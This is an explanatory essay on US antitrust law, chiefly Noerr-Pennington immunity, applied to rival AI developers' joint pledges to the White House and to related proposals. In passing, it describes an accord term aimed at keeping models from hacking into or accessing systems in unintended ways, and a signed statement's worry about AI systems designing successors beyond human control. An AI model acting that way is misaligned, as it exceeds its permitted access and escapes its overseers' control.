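# Noerr-Pennington Immunity and AI Firms' Joint Pledges to Government

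## The antitrust rule and the immunity for petitioning government

Under Noerr-Pennington immunity, genuine attempts to influence government action do not violate United States antitrust law, even when rivals make them jointly and intend to hurt a competitor. The name comes from two Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s, one about railroads and one about coal, in which companies had asked officials to act. Since 2023, rival AI developers have also appeared with officials at the White House and at international summits to make pledges about their own conduct. It is much less clear how far the immunity protects such pledges.

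On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies undertook to run "robust internal controls", work with an outside auditor and set up board committees to evaluate the results. Nvidia mainly makes chips, but the other five compete to build AI models. A customer who pays for one of their chatbots might sue, believing that the signers also used the occasion to agree to hold back better products. The companies could answer that they were dealing with the President, as anyone may, and the court would have to decide whether that is a defense.

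An actual lawsuit predates the accord and concerns a different alleged agreement. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a proposed class action that four subscribers filed on 18 September over an alleged deal to slow AI development. The plaintiffs say they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, so the suit contests only their other conduct. No known court decision applies the immunity to an AI pledge, so anyone who applies it to one is arguing by analogy from cases about railroads, coal mines and trucks.

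### What Section 1 forbids, and who can sue

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Because any contract restrains someone, a literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business, and courts have long read the section to forbid only unreasonable restraints. The section also requires at least two parties, so it does not reach a developer that decides on its own to delay a model. It does cover an agreement among five developers to delay their models, whatever their reasons.

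Courts judge such an agreement under one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between competitors, without examining the effects, because experience has shown that these kinds nearly always harm competition. Under the rule of reason, they examine the market and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits the defendants claim. Defendants much prefer the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to prove a good deal about the economics. It is hard to say which test would apply to a safety agreement among AI developers, but the choice matters only if the immunity does not apply, because conduct it covers does not violate the Act under either test.

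The Justice Department and private plaintiffs can both enforce Section 1. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act of 1914, anyone injured "in his business or property" by an antitrust violation may sue in federal court and recover three times the damages, plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. Courts can also order the conduct to stop. Trebling makes a consumer case worth bringing. If ten million subscribers each overpaid by two dollars a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million and the judgment $720 million. A company facing that much liability wants to know early whether it has an immunity.

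### Railroads, coal and trucking licenses

After the Second World War, trucks were taking long-distance freight from the railroads, and the railroads had come to see the competition as a threat to their survival. The U.S. Supreme Court described their response in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961). Twenty-four eastern railroads and an association of their presidents hired a public relations firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to turn lawmakers and the public against the truckers. The campaign claimed that heavy trucks wrecked the roads, broke the weight limits and paid too little tax. Much of the material appeared under the names of seemingly independent citizens and civic groups, although Byoir had largely written it and the railroads had paid for it. The campaign succeeded in Pennsylvania, where the governor vetoed the "Fair Truck Bill", which would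 have let trucks carry heavier loads.

Forty-one truck operators and their trade association sued and won at trial. The judge accepted that merely trying to influence legislation was legal, but he found this campaign malicious, because its only purpose was to destroy a competitor, and fraudulent, because it used front groups. He gave the individual truckers only nominal damages, since their lost business came from a valid veto, but he gave the association substantial damages and forbade the railroads to continue their publicity. The appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent.

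Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that the Sherman Act applies to restraints created by private parties, so nobody violates it when valid government action produces the restraint. He then compared the railroads' agreement with those that Section 1 ordinarily condemns, such as price-fixing agreements and boycotts, in which the members "jointly give up their trade freedom" or help one another take away somebody else's. The railroads had instead agreed to lobby, and the Act did not apply to their activities, at least so far as these were "mere solicitation of governmental action". An AI pledge in which rivals promise to withhold or delay a product looks much more like giving up trade freedom than like lobbying, and the President's presence when they make it does not obviously change that.

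The coal case began when the trustees of the United Mine Workers' welfare fund sued the partners in a small company, Phillips Brothers Coal, for about $55,000 in unpaid royalties. Phillips responded with an antitrust claim, which the U.S. Supreme Court describes at length in *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965). Phillips alleged that the union and the large coal operators had decided that the industry's problem was overproduction and that the solution was to eliminate the small companies. Under the alleged plan, the union would stop resisting mechanization and would press every operator to accept the same wage scale, whether or not they could afford it. The large operators would refuse to lease coal land to nonunion firms or to buy or sell their coal.

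Two parts of the alleged plan involved lobbying the government. The union and the operators together persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, which made it hard for small firms to compete for its long-term contracts. They also urged the TVA to buy less on the spot market, where much of the coal was exempt from that wage order. Four large companies then waged what Phillips called a collusive price war in that market.

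The jury awarded $90,000 against the union, before trebling. The trial judge had told jurors that the approaches to the Secretary and the TVA were lawful unless their purpose was to drive small operators out of business. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong and sent the case back. *Noerr* protects a joint effort to influence officials "regardless of intent or purpose", even when the effort is part of a wider scheme that is illegal. Phillips could not recover losses caused by the Secretary's wage order, which was the act of a public official whom nobody accused of joining the conspiracy.

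The immunity for lobbying did not cover the rest of the alleged scheme. The agreement to press the operators' wage scale on other companies, if Phillips could prove it, had no exemption from the antitrust laws, and the Court thought any claim to exemption for the collusive bidding would be "frivolous at best". The lobbying was lawful even if the rest of the scheme was not. But the Court noted that a trial judge may still let the jury hear about protected lobbying if it helps to show the purpose and character of the other dealings and is not unduly prejudicial. For AI companies, this means that drafts of a joint letter to Congress could be used as evidence of a separate agreement, even though the letter itself is immune.

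Both decisions concerned efforts to influence legislators and executive officials. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) extended the rule to administrative agencies and the courts. Highway carriers had allegedly agreed to oppose nearly every application that competitors made for operating rights, "with or without probable cause", and paid for this from a common fund, with monthly contributions proportional to each carrier's income. Justice William Douglas wrote that the right to petition "extends to all departments of the Government", so rivals may jointly use agencies and courts to press their interests against a competitor.

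The defendants still lost at this stage. The complaint alleged that they were using the proceedings to shut competitors out of the agencies and courts. If true, this would bring them within the sham exception, under which firms lose immunity for using the petitioning process itself to harm competitors. Douglas also made a distinction that was not needed in *Noerr*, writing that misrepresentations the law tolerates in political campaigning lose their protection in adjudication, where a tribunal decides a case on evidence. An AI company that gives false evidence in a licensing case therefore has less protection than one that exaggerates in a White House meeting.

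### Two grounds, and why the choice matters

*California Motor Transport* gives two reasons for making lobbying immune from antitrust law, both taken from *Noerr*. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the California court where the subscribers sued, likewise referred to the doctrine's "twin pillars" in *In re Airport Car Rental Antitrust Litigation* (1982).

The statutory ground for the immunity is that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business, and nothing in the Act's history suggests a purpose to regulate politics. Representative government also depends on people telling their representatives what they want, and those with money at stake often know the facts. It would be strange for Congress to have stopped legislatures from hearing from businesses about lawful restraints on trade without saying so.

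The constitutional basis for the immunity is the First Amendment right to petition the government, but *Noerr* itself was decided on statutory grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not reach the railroads' conduct, and said in a footnote that it therefore did not need to consider their First Amendment defense. The right to petition was a reason to read the Act that way, because the Court would not "lightly impute to Congress" an intent to invade that right. *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc. (1961)*, an MTSU encyclopedia entry, instead describes the decision as a holding that penalizing the railroads violated the First Amendment, as do many other summaries. By 1972 the constitutional language had become prominent, and Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed only with the result in *California Motor Transport*, complained that the majority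 was trampling on the right it invoked.

The difference hardly matters for a plain request to Congress, since either ground protects it. It starts to matter for speech that contains no request. Suppose five AI developers publish a joint statement saying that the newest models are becoming dangerous and that responsible companies ought to move more slowly, without asking any official to act.

The constitutional right to petition offers the developers little protection here because there is no petition. They can still invoke freedom of speech, which protects their opinion as an opinion but not words that carry out an illegal agreement. Douglas based this limit on *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), in which the Court had upheld an injunction against picketing to enforce an unlawful boycott. Nearly all agreements consist of words, and protecting the words for that reason alone would make it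 "practically impossible" to enforce the laws against restraints of trade. So the same sentence about moving more slowly could be protected commentary, or it could be how each developer tells the other four that it will hold back if they do.

The statutory ground depends instead on whether Congress meant the Sherman Act to regulate the kind of activity at issue, so it can protect more than requests to government. In the 1970s the National Organization for Women campaigned to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment, and Missouri sued under the antitrust laws. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in *State of Missouri v. National Organization for Women Inc* (1980) that Congress had not intended the Act to cover such activities. Withholding convention business goes well beyond asking a legislator for a vote, but it fell outside the Act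 because its goal was political.

AI companies could try to borrow that reasoning, but it would probably not help them much. The organization was a political group that did not compete with Missouri's hotels, whereas AI developers sell rival products, and an agreement to move more slowly would restrain the market in which they sell them. Read closely, *Noerr* itself protects only solicitation of government action. A joint statement that solicits nothing would therefore have a weak claim to immunity, whether the companies defended it as political activity or as free speech. Even without immunity, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the statement reflected an agreement and that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade.

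How long the immunity lasts also depends on whether it rests on the Sherman Act or the Constitution. Congress can amend the Act and the Supreme Court can reinterpret it, but no statute can take away a constitutional right. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Antitrust and Corruption* urges the Court to overrule *Noerr*. It argues that the decision rested on an idealized picture of politics that underrates corruption, and that later courts, building on a reading adopted to avoid a constitutional question, have extended the immunity far beyond its original reasons. The objection has some force, but it is a proposal to change the law, and a company deciding what to sign this year has to go by current law.

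### What the immunity does not depend on

Motive is irrelevant to the immunity. Even assuming that the railroads' sole purpose was to destroy the truckers, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the railroads, because people commonly seek laws that will help them and hurt their competitors. The railroads' use of front groups and distorted publicity didn't change the result, though the Court called the deception reprehensible. The truckers also lost some goodwill from the publicity itself, but the Court held that this didn't matter because any hard-fought campaign is likely to have that effect.

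Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts that AI companies are sincere in asking for safety regulation while they also seek antitrust exemptions. The charge that they want regulation for selfish reasons may hurt them in Congress, but selfish reasons do not make them lose the immunity as long as they really want the government action they ask for. However, the U.S. Supreme Court made clear in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the immunity does not cover every joint activity genuinely intended to influence government.

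Immunity also does not depend on public benefit. The railroads did not have to prove that heavy trucks damaged the roads, because the legislature and the executive decide whether a law should pass. By the same reasoning, AI companies' joint promise to hold back a dangerous model gains no immunity from being a good idea. The companies can try to make the safety argument under the rule of reason, but they would then be defending the restraint itself, which is expensive and uncertain.

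Noerr-Pennington immunity is easy to confuse with two other protections. State-action immunity, recognized in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), protects a restraint that a state itself imposes, whereas Noerr-Pennington immunity protects the people who ask a government to impose one. An exemption enacted by Congress removes some kind of conduct from the antitrust laws, so it can cover what companies do in the market as well as what they say to officials. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That request is petitioning, but starting the slowdown before an exemption is granted would not be.

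For a particular pledge, the questions are best taken in this order, before anyone drafts the final text or pleads the defense in court:

1. Which sentences ask a government for something, which promise what the companies will do, and what have the companies done since?
2. Can a promise made to an official count as a petition?
3. Did the government's act cause the harm, or did the companies' own?
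4. Where did the companies stop announcing the pledge and start carrying it out?
5. Did they want the government action they sought, or were they using the process to hurt a rival?
6. Was the government they addressed American or foreign?

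## Taking a pledge apart into requests, promises and later conduct

A joint pledge usually reaches the public as one document with several signatures. By the time anyone sues over it, the companies have done up to six separate things: talked among themselves, talked with officials, asked the government to act, promised something about their own conduct, announced the result, and then acted in the market. A court will consider these acts separately. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court judged the lobbying separately from the alleged wage agreement, although both belonged to the same plan. Anyone judging an AI pledge should likewise identify each act, its date and the people involved before asking whether the immunity covers it.

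### Six acts around one accord

The September 2026 accord is a convenient example because most of the acts took place in public within a few weeks. The talks among the companies are the hardest to see. In mid-September, Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said AI development needed to slow down, a view Anthropic's Dario Amodei had set out in an essay on 12 September. Public remarks like these do not prove that the companies also talked in private, but a plaintiff would ask what they told each other between the remarks and the signing.

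The White House had already convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies in early August to clear up confusion about how it would regulate the most advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the meeting led to a new voluntary framework. On 29 September the executives returned for a closed-door lunch with President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. The competitors sat at the same table, so they were talking to officials and to one another at the same time. If one of them had mentioned a planned release date, the others would have heard it.

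The announcement followed on the White House driveway, where Trump took questions for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said the executives had also agreed to reduce local opposition to data centers by giving more money to schools or lowering energy costs, as Rugaber and colleagues reported, but press accounts of the accord's text describe no such term. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one", a phrase that plaintiffs could use against them in an antitrust case. Both remarks came from the announcement, and someone analyzing the pledge should not read them into its text without checking whether the companies agreed to them.

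The request and the promises are in the document, and the later conduct is whatever the companies do after signing it, such as hiring auditors or postponing a model. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September, the day before the signing, so that delay can't have carried out a promise made in the document, although a plaintiff might try to connect it to some earlier understanding. The signers also agreed to keep meeting, so carrying out the accord includes a new round of talks among rivals, and each meeting would need the same examination as the talks before the signing.

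### Documents that ask the government to act

A sentence in a pledge is usually a request, or at least a hint at one, if only the government can do what it describes, and a promise if the companies can do it themselves. A few sentences, such as a warning about dangerous models or advice to other developers, are neither, and it is better to mark them that way than to force them into one group.

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, is mostly a request. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They included Amodei and several of his cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signers first make a factual claim, that the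 world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow progress across the industry, and then ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They are particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

The signers do not ask any company to slow down now or offer to slow down themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one later with third-party support. Nolan also describes labs that want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. That explains why the signers went to Washington, but it is commentary and should not be sorted with the statement's text.

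The signatures also raise the question of whether the signers spoke for their companies. A researcher who signs a public letter does not normally bind an employer, but a chief executive's signature is harder to separate from the company. To present the statement as an agreement among rival companies, a plaintiff would have to show that the executives signed for their companies and identify something in it that the companies agreed to do.

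The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is an even clearer request, since a bill has no effect unless legislators pass it. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would need no license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates complained that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

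Only Anthropic was reported to be behind this draft bill, so it is not a joint pledge. It would raise a Section 1 question only if rivals had agreed on it or on some conduct connected with it. The public learned of the draft from a leak, not a planned announcement. The bill is still a useful comparison because everything in it depends on government action. If five developers circulated the same text with a cover letter promising to follow its rules until Congress voted, the cover letter would contain a promise, while the bill itself would remain a request.

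### Documents that mainly promise

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the companies agreed to undertake immediately. Crowell's *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a law firm's client note, summarizes them under the headings of safety, security and public trust. The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally before release and to share information about managing AI risks. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased "model weights", the numbers that make a trained model work, and to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Finally, they promised to develop technical ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI systems to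 help with major social problems.

The companies could do all of this without any new law, so these are promises. The administration said it was preparing an executive order and pursuing legislation, but it was describing its own plans. Anyone sorting the document should record who made each statement, because it is easy to mistake the government's plans for company requests, especially when officials and executives appear together.

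Two of the 2023 promises need more attention than the rest for antitrust purposes. The first, to test before release, can delay a product. At least in Crowell's summary, it includes no rule for what happens when a model does badly in its tests, and so doesn't commit a company to withholding one. The second is to share information across the industry and with governments, academics and civil society. Sharing a method for tricking a chatbot into dangerous answers differs greatly from sharing a launch schedule, but a broadly worded promise about managing risks could be read to cover both. The sorting should therefore record the wording of the promise separately from what the companies later shared.

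The Ratepayer Protection Pledge concerns electricity. Trump previewed it in his State of the Union address on 24 February 2026, and the White House published it on 5 March. Seven major technology and AI companies reportedly signed it at a White House roundtable. As Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* explains, its purpose is to keep the cost of powering data centers off household electricity bills. The companies agreed to:

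- build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centers need, and pay its full cost;
- pay for the new power delivery infrastructure their facilities require;
- negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity;
- invest in jobs and training where they build data centers;
- work with grid operators to make backup generators available when electricity is scarce.

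These are again almost entirely promises. The promise to negotiate rates differs slightly because keeping it will involve asking state officials for something. Those requests will be separate acts, made later to other governments, and the pledge signed in Washington contains only the promise to make them.

The five promises deal with how competing companies pay for something they all need, and Section 1 covers agreements among buyers as well as among sellers. None of the promises limits how many AI products a company may sell or when it may release them. A company that has to pay for new power generation might build data centers more slowly, but that would be an indirect effect of a promise about costs and should be recorded as such, not as a promise to limit output.

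### The September 2026 accord and its title

Reports use different names for the accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". But the document that Trump posted on Truth Social is titled the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, and several news reports that link to the post. Duball lists the same six companies and four points, so both names refer to one document. The President's published title is the better one to use. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term.

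A smaller disagreement is about the document's length. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it a one-page pact, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts two pages, one of them for signatures. The signers were Amodei, Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. Trump also signed, and said he did so "as president".

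Mascellino gives the fullest account of the terms, which consist of four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
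3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies can carry out all four layers themselves, so the layers are promises. Some reports describe them more as advice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the accord urges developers of frontier models to adopt them, while Rugaber and colleagues write that the signers would put them in place. The two descriptions are compatible, because the signers committed themselves and also set an example for competitors who had not signed. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). An invitation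 to other companies is not a request to the government, so it should be recorded separately from any petition.

The sentence about legislation is harder to classify. The signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in laws and regulations. Only the government can do that, but the signers did not ask it to, and they named no bill, agency or date. They also committed to the four steps whether or not a law followed. The sentence is at most a weak request, and it looks weaker still given Trump's statement earlier the same day that his government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails".

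The remaining promise, to meet regularly and establish "standards and best practices" for AI safety, gets less press attention than the auditors but would probably matter more to a plaintiff. A company can hire an auditor or set up a board committee on its own, and several signers already had similar controls, but the meetings require the companies to act together. The accord's reported terms restrict the meetings to the subject of safety but do not otherwise limit what the companies may discuss.

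It is also uncertain to whom the companies made their promises. The signers wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which suggests that each of the six companies promised to look after its own models. Trump, however, told reporters that "They're really going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The signers' wording is better evidence of what they agreed to than Trump's description, but the plan for regular meetings gives his description some support.

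### A report to the government

The sixth document, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), is neither mainly a request nor a conventional pledge. On 5 December 2026 the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

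A company that tells the government about a danger is communicating with officials, but not necessarily asking them to do anything. The companies also announced decisions about their own conduct. They were withholding their methods, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks. Both had also moved their switch to the newer standards up to the first half of 2027. These decisions belong in a separate category from the report to the government, even though the same statement contains both.

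The statement includes two kinds of limit that a summary might easily confuse. Withholding an attack method keeps research from the public, while adding a safeguard restricts what paying customers can do with a model. Neither is a promise to postpone a model. It would also matter whether the companies made these decisions separately and announced them together, or agreed on them first. They made the discoveries separately, but that does not show how they chose the common deadline.

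A request can also come from the government. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the National Security Agency wanted both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. If they later adopt one, the agency's request, any reply and any agreement between the companies will be separate acts, and the records of each should show who proposed what.

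### The documents compared

The table sorts the six documents by their reported terms. "None" in the enforcement column means that nobody has been publicly assigned to enforce the promises. It doesn't rule out a lawsuit under some other law.

| Document | Request to government | Promise by companies | Limit on output or release | Drafter | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | None reported | Testing, information sharing, security, labels for AI content, public reports, research | No fixed limit; testing comes before release | Biden administration secured and announced them; authorship of the wording not reported | None |
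| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March 2026 | None now; companies will negotiate rates with states | Pay for power and grid upgrades, invest locally, share backup power | None; higher costs might slow building | White House published it; authorship of the wording not reported | None; enforceability unclear |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI | None | None | Not reported; employees of rival companies signed | Nothing to enforce |
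| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | At most a hint that the steps might become law | Internal controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board committee, regular meetings | None stated; fixing a problem might delay a model | Disputed between company leaders and White House | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Anthropic's draft AI bill, October 2026 | Pass the bill | None reported | None by agreement; the law would let government block some models | Anthropic | Government, through the courts, if enacted |
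| Anthropic and OpenAI cryptography statement, December 2026 | None reported; it describes a report already made | Withhold methods, restrict access, add safeguards, switch standards sooner | Limits on publishing research and on some uses of models | Anthropic and OpenAI | None |

None of the six contains a reported promise to delay or withhold an AI model for a fixed period. The 2023 testing promise and the accord's promise to fix problems come closest, but both leave each release decision to the company. This makes them easier to defend than, for example, an agreement to stop releasing models until spring. The reported promises don't show whether the companies made a stricter agreement in private.

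Authorship is the hardest column to fill in from public sources, because officials tend to say they obtained a commitment and executives tend to say they volunteered it. Mascellino writes that the White House "secured" the September accord's commitment, and Basu writes that Trump "extracted" it. But Scribner and colleagues reported Zuckerberg as saying that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles. Both accounts could be true if the companies wrote a text that the White House had demanded. Dated drafts and emails would be much better evidence of authorship than public statements.

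It is also unclear who will supervise the accord. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Trump said he would name an official to oversee it and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He did not say what either could do to a company that broke its promises. Johnson described the document as a set of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations", and Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. A committee that could enforce the promises would change the accord's entry in the table, but if it only received reports, each company would still decide whether to keep its promises.

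## Whether a promise made to government is a petition

Noerr-Pennington immunity protects attempts to influence government action, but the AI pledges consist mostly of promises. A company that tells the President "we will hire an outside auditor" has not obviously asked him for anything. The companies' best argument is that the promise is itself a way to influence him, because officials have less reason to regulate an industry that regulates itself. No court is known to have ruled on that argument for a promise made at the White House. The nearest cases concern cigarette makers that settled with the states and foreign steelmakers that told the State Department they would limit their exports.

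### Self-regulation as an argument against legislation

Asking the government not to act is petitioning, just as asking it to act is. The railroads in *Noerr* sought a veto that left Pennsylvania's truck weight limits unchanged. An industry that tells legislators "you don't need this bill, because we have dealt with the problem" is making the same kind of request, and rivals may make it together. Legislators will not believe them without evidence, so the companies bring a list of commitments. On this view, the commitments are part of the argument against the bill, and antitrust liability for making them would penalize the companies for making that argument.

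Officials who threaten regulation often care more about changing what companies do than about passing a law, and they may give up the law in exchange for the change. A company that offers such a bargain is plainly trying to influence an official decision.

This reasoning, however, protects making the promise much better than it protects keeping it. Suppose five AI developers tell a Senate committee that they will delay the release of every new model by 90 days if it drops a licensing bill, and the committee drops it. A testing company that had hoped to sell license inspections cannot sue over the lost business, because the committee's decision caused the loss. A subscriber who gets a better model 90 days late has a stronger claim, because no law required the delay. To defeat that claim, the developers need authority that the immunity covers keeping the promise as well as making it, and the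 best they have is the tobacco cases.

### The tobacco settlement

In the mid-1990s, states began suing the largest American cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating smokers. According to *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), a federal appeals decision from the Third Circuit, the companies and the state attorneys general jointly asked Congress for a national settlement in June 1997. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept federal oversight. In return, they would get protection from many lawsuits and an explicit antitrust exemption for working together on the settlement's goals.

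Congress rejected the plan in the spring of 1998, but the two sides kept negotiating. On 23 November 1998 the companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. It set baseline payments of about $200 billion over 25 years and contained no antitrust exemption.

The big companies sold 98% of the country's cigarettes. They allegedly feared that smaller companies with no settlement to pay for would undercut them. Several terms of the agreement made it expensive for smaller companies to grow. A small company that joined later owed nothing while it stayed near its historic market share, but had to pay if it grew beyond that. The agreement also encouraged states to pass laws requiring companies that hadn't joined to put money in escrow for every pack they sold, about 27 cents in 2001. A state that passed and enforced such a law protected its settlement income from cuts.

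A.D. Bedell, a cigarette wholesaler, sued on behalf of itself and 900 others, calling the arrangement a cartel to limit output. The wholesalers said a price rise of 19 cents a pack would have paid for the settlement. By the time they sued, the big companies had raised the wholesale price by 76 cents.

The Third Circuit agreed that the wholesalers had properly alleged an antitrust violation but ruled against them because the companies were immune. The right to petition includes going to court, and other courts had extended it to steps connected with litigation, such as letters threatening to sue. The judges saw no reason to treat a settlement with the government differently. They cited *Campbell v. City of Chicago* (1987), in which another appeals court had protected two taxi companies that settled their lawsuits against the city in exchange for a favorable ordinance. The immunity also covers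 harm from the government action that a petition produces, so the wholesalers could not recover for harm caused by the new state laws.

The wholesalers had a serious counterargument in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), where the Supreme Court said that a consent judgment does not protect a defendant from liability for violating outsiders' rights, even if the judgment contemplates the conduct. The Third Circuit answered that the earlier case involved private conduct years after a decree and did not mention Noerr-Pennington immunity. The distinction is weak, because the wholesalers were also complaining about prices that private companies had charged after signing.

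The second half of the opinion makes the first half harder to defend. The companies had also claimed state-action immunity, which covers private conduct only if the state actively supervises whatever restrains competition. The court rejected this defense because the states policed the companies' advertising but had no say over their prices or output. The injury, it explained, "resulted from the tobacco companies' conduct after implementation" of the agreement. But if private conduct caused the injury, it is not obvious why an immunity for petitioning should cover that conduct. The court replies in a footnote that petitioning immunity extends to a wider range of government acts than state-action immunity does. That may explain why the states' own acts needed no supervision, but it does not make the companies' pricing decisions acts of the states.

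Critics made related complaints at the time. The American Antitrust Institute urged the Supreme Court to take the case, objecting that the ruling protected more than the petitioning that had produced the settlement. In its brief in *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris*, the Cato Institute called the settlement a massive conspiracy that neither immunity could protect. The Court declined to hear the case in 2002 (according to the case summary by NAAG, the association of state attorneys general), which does not mean it endorsed the ruling below.

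A smoker then brought a similar case in California, suing the state's attorney general and the four largest manufacturers on behalf of consumers. Illston (2005) dismissed it at trial level in *Sanders v. Lockyer*, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed in *Sanders v. Brown*. According to FindLaw's *Sanders v. Brown* (2007), the court held that a company is immune when it negotiates a settlement with a state body, and it regarded negotiation as speech directed at a government body. It also rejected the claims about how the companies operated under the agreement and the state laws that followed.

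The Ninth Circuit disagreed with the Third Circuit about state action. It treated the agreement and the laws as the state's own direct acts, which needed no active supervision. May (2012) reports in *Tobacco Firms in Master Settlement Agreement Were Immune from Competitor’s Antitrust Claims* that the Sixth Circuit later applied both immunities too, in a suit by a cigarette company that had entered the market in 2000 and joined the agreement in 2004.

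Three appeals courts have therefore protected the tobacco companies, but only in *Bedell* did the result depend entirely on petitioning immunity. In the other two cases, the states' own role gave the companies a second defense. According to Competition Policy International's *Noerr-Pennington’s Furtherance Standard for Petitioning Immunity*, the Supreme Court has never decided whether a settlement is a petition, and most lower courts have refused immunity to settlements between private opponents. The article argues that a settlement with the government should have immunity. For AI companies, *Sanders* is the most important of the three decisions because it binds the California court hearing the subscribers' suit.

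### What a White House pledge lacks

The tobacco companies were negotiating to settle lawsuits against them, and courts already treated litigation as a form of petitioning. The White House had not sued the AI companies that signed the September 2026 accord, so those companies cannot describe their promises as part of litigation.

The states also released their claims against the tobacco companies, which only the states could do. This is probably the most important difference, because petitioning means seeking an official act, and a release is one. President Trump signed the accord "as president", but no reported term required him to do or refrain from doing anything.

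The settlement was also binding. State courts entered consent decrees and kept authority to enforce them, with contempt orders if necessary, and the attorneys general could inspect the companies' records for seven years. But nobody is responsible for enforcing the accord. That doesn't by itself prove that a promise was not a petition, since people can petition and get nothing, but it does make any decision by the signers to hold back a model more clearly their own.

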